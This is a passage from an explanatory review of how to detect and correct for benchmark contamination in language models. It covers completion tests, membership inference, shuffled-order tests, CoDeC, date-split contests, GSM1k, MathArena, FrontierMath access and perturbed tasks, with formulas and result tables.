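Both floors have a weakness. The LiveMathBench floor comes from testing the same model on new questions, which may be harder to guess than MATH's. The Llama floor comes from testing a different model on the same questions, some of which Llama may also have seen. The floor is fairly high with 80% of the text showing, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 5 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, a school competition held after the model's release. With 60% showing, it completed none of them. Its 54.6% rate on MATH with 60% showing is far above either floor, and exposure is the only plausible explanation.

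The partial-prompt accuracy is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of their text, and 72.2% when given the full text. Wu and colleagues contrast the 53.6% with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. But under the same settings, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 1.6% of the complete questions, so it was unlikely to score well on partial ones even if its training data had included them. The chat version of Llama is a fairer comparison. It correctly answered 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of those cut at 60%, so either its training data also included some of the problems or the first part of a question is sometimes enough to guess the answer.

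### Random rewards and the Qwen results

The leak also mattered for a surprising claim about reinforcement learning that rested on the same model and test. Normally the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Shao and others reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5's mathematics scores also rose when the rewards were random or plainly wrong, while the same training did little for Llama. If Qwen2.5's reasoning improved, it did so without any information about which answers were right.

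Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect of random rewards on MATH-500 by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B a reward of 1 half the time, at random. They found that much of the gain came from the model getting used to a chat format rather than improving at mathematics. Before any reinforcement learning, it scored 50.6% on questions in that format and 72.2% on the bare text. Training raised its score to about the level it had already reached on bare questions.

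To see whether recall explained the rest, they generated new problems by combining whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into random arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps. The answers often run to many decimal places, and a model almost never matches them exactly, so they replaced the all-or-nothing reward for correct answers with a graded one:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

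Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer that is off by 1 or more loses half the reward, and it loses the other half in proportion to the relative error.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these problems, until it beat the best of sixteen attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains on five-step problems, which mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. With inverted rewards, performance collapsed.

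Wu and colleagues also suggest how random rewards could raise scores on MATH-500. The training algorithm limits how far a token's probability can move in one update to 20% of its old value. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random increases and decreases roughly cancel. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible, so only the lower limit takes effect and the probability tends to rise. Random rewards therefore reinforce tokens to which the model already gives a high probability, and for MATH-500 these include the right answers.

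They conclude that contamination, not Qwen2.5's mathematical strength, explains the effect. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for exposure. The generated problems are new, but they also differ from MATH-500 in kind and in how they are scored. And the mechanism works on any answer the model is confident of, whether it remembers the answer or can calculate it. A better control would be new competition problems that the model solves as reliably as it solves MATH-500. Still, a rise in Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score isn't evidence of better reasoning when the model can produce so many of the answers without reading the whole question.

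### Code is easy to complete without having seen it

Code models have reproduced whole solutions word for word. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024), Ramos, Canelas and colleagues gave CodeGen-Multi, a 2022 model with 6 billion weights, the start of a corrected function from Defects4J, a benchmark of real bugs in Java programs. The model wrote the next twelve lines exactly as they appear in the human fix, including the comments. One of these lines multiplies a length by 3 to estimate how much memory to reserve, with the comment "assume 3 matches". The task doesn't require the number 3, so a model that fixed the bug independently would have had little reason to write that line.

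Most code is less arbitrary than this. Ramos and colleagues tested recall across whole files by giving nine models the code up to various points and checking whether they reproduced the next five tokens exactly. CodeGen-Multi did so 82% of the time on Defects4J. But on files from projects that appeared on GitHub in 2024, which the models probably had not seen, the average across models was still 47% for Java and 48% for Python. This suggests that models can predict the next five tokens from habit and context about half the time, so a tester who used zero as the baseline would mistake ordinary prediction for memorisation.

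CodeGen-Multi scored 34 percentage points higher on Defects4J than on the new projects, and Gemma 2 scored 14 points higher. The Llama 3.1 models scored about the same on old benchmarks and new projects. Differences in style between famous old projects and recent ones may explain part of the gap. The measure can also miss memorised code. In one case, Llama 3.1 put a line break inside a function header where the original had none, so the five tokens no longer matched.

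These models are now old, and OpenAI has since tested newer ones for memorised bug fixes. Bordt and Pawelczyk looked for memorised text in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Much of what that model completed word for word was licence notices and other boilerplate, which appear at the top of many files and have no bearing on whether it can program.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, set their floor too low. They took 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and asked six models to restore either a blanked-out word or a wrong answer option. On average, they flagged 72.5% of questions as memorised. For the blanked-out word, their floor was the chance of picking it at random from the whole vocabulary, about 0.002%. But a reader who has never seen the question can often guess the word from the rest of the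 sentence. New questions written in the same style would have given a usable floor. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, restored no words correctly but had the highest overall rate of flagged questions because it partly matched so many options. Reddy M and Karmakar read this as a special form of memorisation, although a fault in extracting the model's answers from its output seems more likely.

### Recall is strong evidence, and its absence is weak

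Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. A test result changes the odds of exposure by this factor:

P(result | exposed) / P(result | not exposed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can complete 30% of the items it trained on and 0.1% of those it didn't. A successful completion is then strong evidence of exposure, because it multiplies the odds by 300 and raises an even chance to 99.7%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.7, which only lowers an even chance to 41%, so it is weak evidence that the model didn't train on the item.

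Failing this test is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions, as the Qwen3 rows in the table show. Given 60% of each question, the base model completed 43.6% of MATH-500, and Alibaba's post-trained version of it completed 7.4%. The post-trained model went through all of the base model's training, so it can't have had less exposure. Post-training only made it less likely to continue someone else's text. The prompt format can also lower the score. When Wu and colleagues put the partial questions in a chat format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on them fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. Outsiders can usually access only the post-trained version of a commercial model.

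When a model completes a passage, the result is stronger evidence of exposure if the text is more arbitrary. Liu and colleagues have the best evidence on this. As described earlier, their retrained models still completed about 40% of the passages whose exact copies had been deleted from the training data. The researchers searched that data for near-copies of some of these passages, chosen at random, and found them every time. After they deleted everything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the 1% that the model could still complete were mostly patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had composed a long, arbitrary text afresh. Their largest model had 2.8 billion weights, and a much more capable one might guess more. But a model that returns a long passage full of arbitrary choices has almost certainly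 trained on that passage or a close variant. The test can't show which of the two the model trained on, or whether the text came from the benchmark's own files.

Neither result measures how much the model relies on recall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the chat version, did much worse than the base model on questions cut off at 60% of their length (31.8% against 53.6%) but better on complete ones (83.6% against 72.2%). Results on the AIME competitions come closer to measuring reliance. Averaged over sixteen attempts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 18% of the 2024 problems when given the full text and 14% when given only the first 40%. For 2025, the figures were 7% and 0%. Recall could therefore account for most of the 2024 score. But the model may not have needed recall if the 2024 problems were easier than the 2025 ones, and with only 30 problems a year the figures are rough.

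### Membership inference and the least likely words

Membership inference means deciding from a model's output probabilities whether a given text was in its training data. It can in principle detect memorisation too weak for the model to recite the text. The tester needs the probability the model gives to each token of the text, which providers of closed models generally don't reveal.

The simplest approach is to average the log-probabilities of all the tokens, but most words in a sentence are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. Min-K%, a method from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), uses only the hard ones, on the hypothesis that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words that surprise the model:

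Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. For a text of ten tokens with k = 20, the score uses the two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is (−3.91 − 3.00)/2, or about −3.5. If training on the text had raised them to 0.2 and 0.3, the score would be about −1.4. The tester picks a threshold and classifies any text that scores above it as seen in training.

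Testers usually report the success of such methods as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. High figures are common, but many are misleading because the unseen texts came from a later date or a different source. For example, a model trained in 2023 assigns low probability to events in 2024 news, so a detector may only be separating the texts by date. A good check is to train a "blind" classifier, which uses only the texts and not the model. If it can also separate the two groups, the detector's success is not evidence of memorisation. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, ran this check on six of their own comparisons, in which the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and the blind classifier separated the groups in all six.

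*Excess Separability* (2026) reports that probability-based methods perform near chance when the two groups are properly matched. A classifier trained on a model's internal activity did little better, with an AUC of 54.0% for texts that appeared once in the training data and 51.9% for those that appeared twice. Similarly, in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, even an ideal comparison model identified few of the documents inserted once.

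*Excess Separability* suggests that benchmark makers should hold back a randomly chosen part of each benchmark as a "matched twin", which MATH and MMLU lack. Because the choice is random, the twin matches the rest of the benchmark in topic, date and difficulty, so any systematic difference in how a model treats the two parts has to come from exposure.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

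Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to test for exposure without a second set of texts. The order of questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so there is no reason for a model that has never seen the file to assign that order a higher probability than any other. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and will then assign the published order a higher probability.

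The tester joins the questions into one long text, computes its log-probability, and does the same for m random shuffles. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had never seen the file:

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)

If 2 out of 99 shuffles are more probable than the published order, p = 3/100 = 0.03. With 99 shuffles, p can never fall below 0.01, and stronger evidence would take a very large number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the file into r consecutive pieces, or shards. For each shard they compute sᵢ, the log-probability of the published order minus the average over shuffles of that shard, and then test whether these differences are above zero on average:

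t = (mean of sᵢ) / (standard deviation of sᵢ / √r)

With 50 shards, a mean difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, t is 2.36 and p is about 0.01.

They tried this on a model with 1.4 billion weights, after mixing ten test sets into its training data. Most of these had about 1,000 questions. Ten copies of a test set were enough to give very strong evidence (p below one in a billion). The method did not detect the three sets that the model saw only once (p between 0.16 and 0.48). In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

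The order test has a better guarantee against false alarms than the other detectors because it compares the same questions in different orders, so differences in topic, date or difficulty cancel out. The guarantee fails if the published order isn't random, for instance if similar questions are grouped together. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU had a non-random order. As a safeguard, they ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical literature, and on the older GPT-2, and excluded files that the test flagged for either model.

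Oren and colleagues found little sign of contamination when they tested four public models on eight benchmarks. The strongest evidence was for Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions, with p = 0.001. They call this result borderline, and if the 31 tests were independent, at least one p-value that small would turn up by chance about 3% of the time. The negative results are informative only about copies of the whole file in its original order. The test would miss contamination if a model learned the questions one at a time from forum threads, or from a post-training dataset that someone had shuffled.

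### Does an example help?

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, uses the fact that language models pick up a great deal from examples in their prompt. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, reasoned that one question from an unfamiliar benchmark makes the next one easier to predict, because it reveals the format and vocabulary. If the model already knows the benchmark, the example adds nothing and may interfere with what it has stored. For each item x, the tester computes the average log-probability of its tokens twice, once alone and once after another item from the same dataset:

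Δ(x) = log p(x after an example) − log p(x alone)

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative. If the example lowers the model's confidence on 410 of 500 items, the score is 82%.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with public training data. It separated datasets the models had trained on from datasets they hadn't with an AUC of 99.9%, against 78.5% for Min-K%. However, the two groups differed in more than exposure. The unseen datasets all came out after the models' training cutoffs and included news and recent benchmarks, while the seen ones were parts of large training corpora. CoDeC scores also reflect familiarity with a type of text as much as with particular items. After fine-tuning on some MMLU questions, a model got a high CoDeC score on other MMLU questions it had never seen. Zawalski and colleagues accept this and say a high score doesn't prove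 that a dataset was in the training data.

CoDeC has no fixed baseline for unseen data. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) set one by running it on Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates both MATH and GSM8K. The table gives CoDeC scores, not accuracies, in percent.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K with redefined arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 14.9 | 1.3 | 0 |
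| Gemma 2 2B | 26.3 | 21.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9 | 28.2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 51.2 | 34.9 | 0 |
| Falcon 3 3B Instruct | 70.8 | 78.1 | 0 |

The usual thresholds for CoDeC treat a score below 60% as no contamination and one above 80% as strong contamination. By those thresholds, every model here except Falcon 3 would count as clean, and Falcon 3 would be undecided. All of them look suspicious when compared with Pythia. Pythia's score is a useful floor, but Pythia is a small model from an earlier generation and differs from the newer ones in more than exposure to these two benchmarks. The newer models have probably trained on far more mathematics of every kind, and that alone could raise their scores. Senatorov and colleagues go too far when they infer that recall is enough to solve much of MATH, because CoDeC doesn't test whether a model can recall an answer.

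The last column shows another weakness. For this version of GSM8K, Senatorov and colleagues kept the word problems but gave +, −, × and ÷ new meanings, which they explained in each prompt. Every score dropped to zero, even Falcon 3's, which had been 78.1%. Presumably an example helps so much with the unfamiliar instructions that it hides any familiarity with the word problems. A low CoDeC score therefore doesn't prove that the questions were new to the model.

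### Checking the detectors against known cases

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, compared three detectors on cases where the model's training data was known. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 verdicts (60%). This is a weak result, since in some of these comparisons a detector could be right half the time by always giving the same verdict. On one set of 32 cases, CoDeC flagged every dataset, whether or not the model had trained on it.

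LLM Dataset Inference combines several membership scores for each text and tests whether, on average, they indicate more exposure to a suspect dataset than to a similar one that the model is known not to have seen. It did best when the training text and held-out text came from the same sources, where it was right in 28 of 32 cases. It was less reliable when Zarzecki and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks, whose makers divide them into a training part and a test part. OLMo 2 had not trained on either part of MMLU or of DROP, a reading test that involves numbers, but the method flagged the training part of both at all three model sizes. This was probably because the two parts differ slightly in difficulty or style. With GSM8K, OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions but not on the test questions, yet CoDeC flagged the training questions at one model size and the test questions at two.

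The third detector, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, has another language model write the comparison texts. That model needs more text to learn from than a benchmark contains. When it had 2,000 texts, its imitations were so poor that a simple classifier could tell them from the originals, and the detector got 12 of 32 cases right. The detector got 23 right when the model had nearly the whole source corpus.

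Zarzecki and colleagues recommend CoDeC only for comparing many models on one dataset to see which stand out. They made this comparison for several commercial model families whose training data is not fully public. Google's Gemma 3 was the only one that dataset inference didn't flag on GSM8K's training questions. They infer that it probably hadn't trained on them, though no one outside Google can check this.

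A negative verdict may also mean only that the test was too weak. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for the smallest share of leaked items that a test would detect 80% of the time, if it wrongly flags 5% of clean benchmarks:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e · √m)

Here m is the number of items, and e is the detector's strength: the difference between its average scores on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 54% corresponds to an e of about 0.14. On a benchmark of 500 items, such a detector would detect a leak only if at least 78% of the items were in the training data. With 5,000 items, the threshold falls to 25%. These figures are rough. When Shihab and colleagues used the formula to plan how many items to test, it was wrong in all nine comparisons that had passed their checks, and they now recommend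 simulating the planned test instead. Still, anyone who reports that a detector found nothing should say how large a leak it could have found.

### Fainter traces after reinforcement learning

Probability-based detectors look for text that training has made more probable, but reinforcement learning raises the probability of the model's own successful answers, which the tester doesn't have. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* reports that existing detectors perform close to random guessing on items used in reinforcement learning. It proposes a method called Self-Critique, which improved the AUC by up to 30%.

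Reinforcement learning can also make earlier exposure harder to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that detectors which recognised leaked items after supervised fine-tuning did worse after a short period of reinforcement learning, although the leak still raised the model's scores. Reasoning models typically go through both stages, so a negative result from one of these detectors is especially weak evidence that such a model was not exposed to the test items.

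Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) found in *LaRA* that contamination during reinforcement learning changes how the model's successive layers represent a question, for example by making them more sensitive to small disturbances. A detector based on these changes outperformed detectors that use only the model's output. But it needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

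## Using tasks the model cannot have seen

Detectors often can't settle whether a closed model has seen a test. A tester can avoid that question by using fresh tasks, which people wrote or published after the model's training cutoff or have kept private. There are three ways to get them:

1. Split by date. The tester takes a source that publishes new problems regularly, such as a programming contest, and compares the model's scores on problems from before and after its cutoff. This is cheap, but the tester doesn't control how hard the new problems are, and they stop being fresh once newer models train on them.
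2. Write a match. The tester pays people to write new problems that resemble an old test in style and difficulty, then compares the two scores. This controls difficulty better, but the labour is expensive.
3. Keep a test private. The tester never publishes the problems. Such a test can stay fresh for years, but outsiders can't check its answers and have to trust whoever holds it.

### Contest problems before and after the cutoff

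In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the engineer Horace He tested it on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces. It solved all ten of the problems he tried from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If ten successes fell at random among twenty problems, all ten would land on the older problems only about once in 185,000 tries, so chance doesn't explain the result. The recent problems might have been harder, though.

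Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark on this idea, *LiveCodeBench*, from 511 dated problems, nearly all from the contest sites LeetCode and AtCoder. DeepSeek's base model with 33 billion weights solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, which they took as its release date. Codestral, a code model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its stated cutoff.

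The monthly figures are rough, because LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month. The grading may also have become stricter, because some of the recent problems had extra tests taken from cases that wrong programs had failed. But if the problems or the grading had become much harder, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models would have shown a comparable fall, and they did not. Scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly steady for all models. Exposure to older LeetCode problems is the best explanation for DeepSeek's fall.

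All these models are now obsolete, but the method has spread to bug fixing. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that keeps collecting new tasks from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Its developers run every model themselves with the same prompts and simple agent software, so differences in tooling don't affect the comparison. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) lists SWE-bench-Live as another benchmark of this kind.

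### A newly written match for GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of new problems created at the data company Scale AI to match GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if their answers disagreed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. The team then removed some so that the answers would be similar in size to GSM8K's, leaving 1,205 problems. The work cost about $180,000.

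GSM1k closely matched GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test may be slightly easier. The table gives the accuracy of some of the models in percent.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
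| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

For a model that solves about half the problems, chance alone can produce a gap of up to 4 points between its scores on GSM8K and on the new problems. The larger drops are real, but even the models that dropped most solved more than half as many new problems as their GSM8K scores would predict.

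The scores of the strongest models of the time did not fall. Either these models were capable enough to solve the problems without memorised answers, or their developers had cleaned the training data better. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score showed no sign of falling, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

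A lower score on new problems doesn't prove that a model trained on the test items. Scores tended to fall more for models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models' scores hardly fell, even though their training data included some GSM8K examples. Math-Shepherd's score fell by 7 points, although it gave GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also overfit a test by training on similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it.

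Scale AI promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so it may no longer be fresh for newer models.

### Correcting for difficulty

If the new tasks are harder than the old ones, a model's score will fall even if it has memorised nothing. A reference group can show how much of the fall to expect:

excess fall = (model's old score − model's new score) − (reference's old score − reference's new score)

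The reference group should have had the same exposure to both sets of tasks. Human contestants usually haven't seen either set. A model with a later cutoff may have seen both, though the older problems have had more time to spread across the web.

The GSM1k results give a real example. Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B had similar scores on GSM8K, so Llama 2 can serve as the reference:

(56.6 − 50.4) − (55.2 − 54.4) = 6.2 − 0.8 = 5.4 points

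The margin of error is up to about 5.5 points, so the excess is only borderline. Llama 2 is also an imperfect reference because it may have been trained on GSM8K. If that raised its score on that test, Phi-2's true excess is larger.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and used human contestants' scores to adjust for differences in difficulty. For each model, they found the human rank that matched its 2025 score, then checked what people at that rank had scored in 2024. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 80% on the 2024 problems and 50% on the 2025 ones. If people at the matching rank scored 55% in 2024, difficulty accounts for 5 points of the model's 30-point fall, leaving an excess of 25 points that it does not explain.

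Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their rank among human contestants predicted. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 33% on AIME 2025 and about 40 points more than predicted on AIME 2024. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a university-run contest that is less well known and so less likely to appear in training data.

The correction assumes that problems harder for people are equally harder for models, which is only roughly true. Across the 2025 contests, the models averaged 69% on number theory and 55% on geometry, so a year with more geometry could lower their scores more than people's.

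### Whether the strongest models still do worse on new tasks

For the strongest models, the gap has largely closed in contest mathematics. GPT-5's high MathArena scores, such as 95% on AIME 2025, are weak evidence of this because OpenAI released the model months after the contest. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad gives better evidence because MathArena tested models shortly after it ended on March 22. It also asks for six full proofs, so a model can't succeed by guessing a number. Enterprise DNA reported that GPT-5.4 scored 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%, whereas the best models had scored close to zero on the previous year's olympiad. A jury of three language models graded the proofs.

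Cheap open models can also solve some recent olympiad problems. According to the software company Cline, Qwen 3.6 35B scored 16 out of 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the same as the median human contestant. It is less certain that these problems were new to the model.

A small gap suggests that the strongest models rely little on stored answers, but they may still have memorised them.

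There is less evidence on current models for code, but in one recent comparison scores were much lower on newer tasks. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Because models may have trained on material about old vulnerabilities, OpenAI also built a version from vulnerabilities published between June and August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 100% on the original version and 39.0% on the recent one. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

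With Sol as the reference, Astra's excess fall is 61 − 73 = −12 points. This doesn't show that Astra was unaffected by exposure, because Sol may have trained on the same old vulnerabilities. Because Astra's score was perfect, we also can't tell how much harder a test it could have passed. The recent vulnerabilities may simply be harder to exploit, and measuring the difference would take human experts or another suitable reference.

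### Uncertain dates and small samples

A date split is reliable only if the cutoff date is accurate. Developers don't always publish one, and post-training may use newer text than pretraining. If the real cutoff is later than the tester thinks, some of the "new" tasks predate it, and the measured fall in scores will be too small. Jain and colleagues used the model's release date when they had no cutoff, which is cautious but leaves fewer problems to test.

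A developer can also update a model after release, and the update may include training on newer problems. MathArena reduces this risk by testing models within hours or a few days of a contest, before a developer is likely to have trained on the problems. A model with web access can find posted solutions without having trained on them, so testers also have to control what it can search.

Contests have few problems, so their results are imprecise. AIME has 30 problems a year. Balunovic and colleagues had each model answer every problem four times and treated the 120 answers as independent. For a model that scores 50%, this gives a margin of error of about 9 points. But four attempts at one problem give less information about a model's general ability than attempts at four different problems. With only 30 independent results, the margin would be 18 points, and the margin for the difference between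 two years' scores would be about 25 points.

By this standard, an excess of 10 to 20 points for one model could be due to chance. The same excess in many models is stronger evidence, but not as strong as it looks, because all of them were tested on the same problems.

### FrontierMath and who has seen a private test

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The hardest ones, in Tier 4, can take a specialist days. Epoch keeps nearly all of the problems private, but one of the companies whose models it tests has had access to many of them.

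Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's first 300 problems. OpenAI received the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout of 50. Epoch could not disclose OpenAI's involvement without its permission, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. According to Epoch, OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on the material. A developer can still use a test to choose between versions of a model without training on it.

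The held-out problems make it possible to check whether access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Part of the test | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds out the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but the check is weak. In Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the results are consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to a 25-point benefit. OpenAI also has the text of all the problems in these tiers, including those whose solutions Epoch holds out.

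In Tier 4, the model did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for the earlier GPT-5 Pro, which solved 5 of the 20 held-out problems and 3 of the other 28. The held-out problems may be easier. Epoch could check this by comparing how other companies' models score on the two groups.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%) in a revised version of Tier 4. OpenAI's access to problems can't explain most of this score. The earlier version had 20 held-out problems, and Epoch removed only seven problems from the tier, so at least 13 held-out problems remained. Astra missed only one problem in all, so it solved at least 12 of these. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the 41, and its developer, Anthropic, had no access to the problems. Access could still account for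 some of Astra's four-problem lead.

Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, most of which outsiders could not have checked. As Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch now also uses problems that no one has solved, so there are no solutions to leak.

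### New problems with familiar solutions

A newly published problem can resemble an older one that already has a solution. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 contest problems and found problems similar to 8 of the 30 from AIME and 1 of the 30 from HMMT. Most of these nine were easy, and they judged that the overlap did not affect the overall results.

The first AIME problem is to find the number bases b, above 9, in which the number written "97" is divisible by the number written "17". In base b, these numbers are 9b + 7 and b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49. Someone had already asked on Quora when b + 7 divides 9b + 7, so a model trained on an answer to that question could solve the supposedly new problem from memory.

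In a similar case on FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the paper. Epoch allows models to search the web during the test, so this was not cheating, but the result is better evidence of the model's ability to find and use mathematics than of its ability to work it out alone.

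If the dates are right and no semantic duplicate exists, a model that solves a fresh task did not recall that item. It may still have used a method it had already learned, because contest problems can usually be solved with known techniques, such as rewriting 9b + 7 to isolate the remainder. Human contestants practise these techniques too.

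## Altering a task while keeping its method

Fresh tasks are hard to compare with old ones because the two may differ in difficulty. A tester can instead change one detail of an old task, such as the names or the numbers, and keep the method of solution the same. The tester can then compare the model's results on each altered task and its original, without needing to know the model's training cutoff. But a change can make a task harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

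### What each change takes away

Suppose a benchmark contains this problem: "Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 3 eggs. How many whole eggs does she have?" The answer is 21. A tester can alter the problem in five ways.

| Change | Example | What a fall in score suggests | What else could cause the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ask how many eggs survive if Mia breaks 3 from her 4 boxes of 6 | Recall depends on the exact text | The new wording is less clear |
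| Names | Tomasz buys light bulbs | Familiar names prompt the recall | The old names carried useful information |
| Numbers | 7 boxes of 12 | The model stored the answer | The arithmetic is harder |
| Irrelevant detail | Two of the boxes are blue | The model fits the problem to a familiar pattern | A sensible reader might think the detail matters |
| Premise | Each box holds 2 more eggs than the one before | The model applies the usual method without checking that it fits | The new problem is harder |

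Changing the wording or names leaves the answer at 21, so a model that still matches the problem to the original can give a stored answer, and a steady score doesn't rule out memorisation. New numbers make the stored answer wrong, but a model can pass by putting them through a stored solution. Changing the premise tests whether the model still applies the stored solution when it no longer works. In this version the boxes hold 6, 8, 10 and 12 eggs, so the correct answer is 33, and a model that answers 21 has probably treated the problem as the original.

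Models also lose accuracy when a problem is changed in ways that have little to do with memory. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typing errors in the prompt lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in "thinking" mode by an average of about 15 percentage points. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), earlier researchers found that reordering the premises of a deductive problem could cut accuracy by over 30%, although the order makes no logical difference.

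A tester therefore has to check that the altered tasks are as hard as the originals. People can solve both versions under a time limit. For changed numbers, the tester can match the number of digits or give the model a calculator. The most general check is to make the same change to fresh tasks, which then take the place of the reference group in calculating the excess fall:

excess fall = (fall on old tasks after the change) − (fall on fresh tasks after the same change)

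The model has no stored answers to the fresh tasks, so any drop in its score on them measures the difficulty that the change adds. The calculation assumes that the change adds equal difficulty to both sets.

### GSM-Symbolic and the size of the numbers

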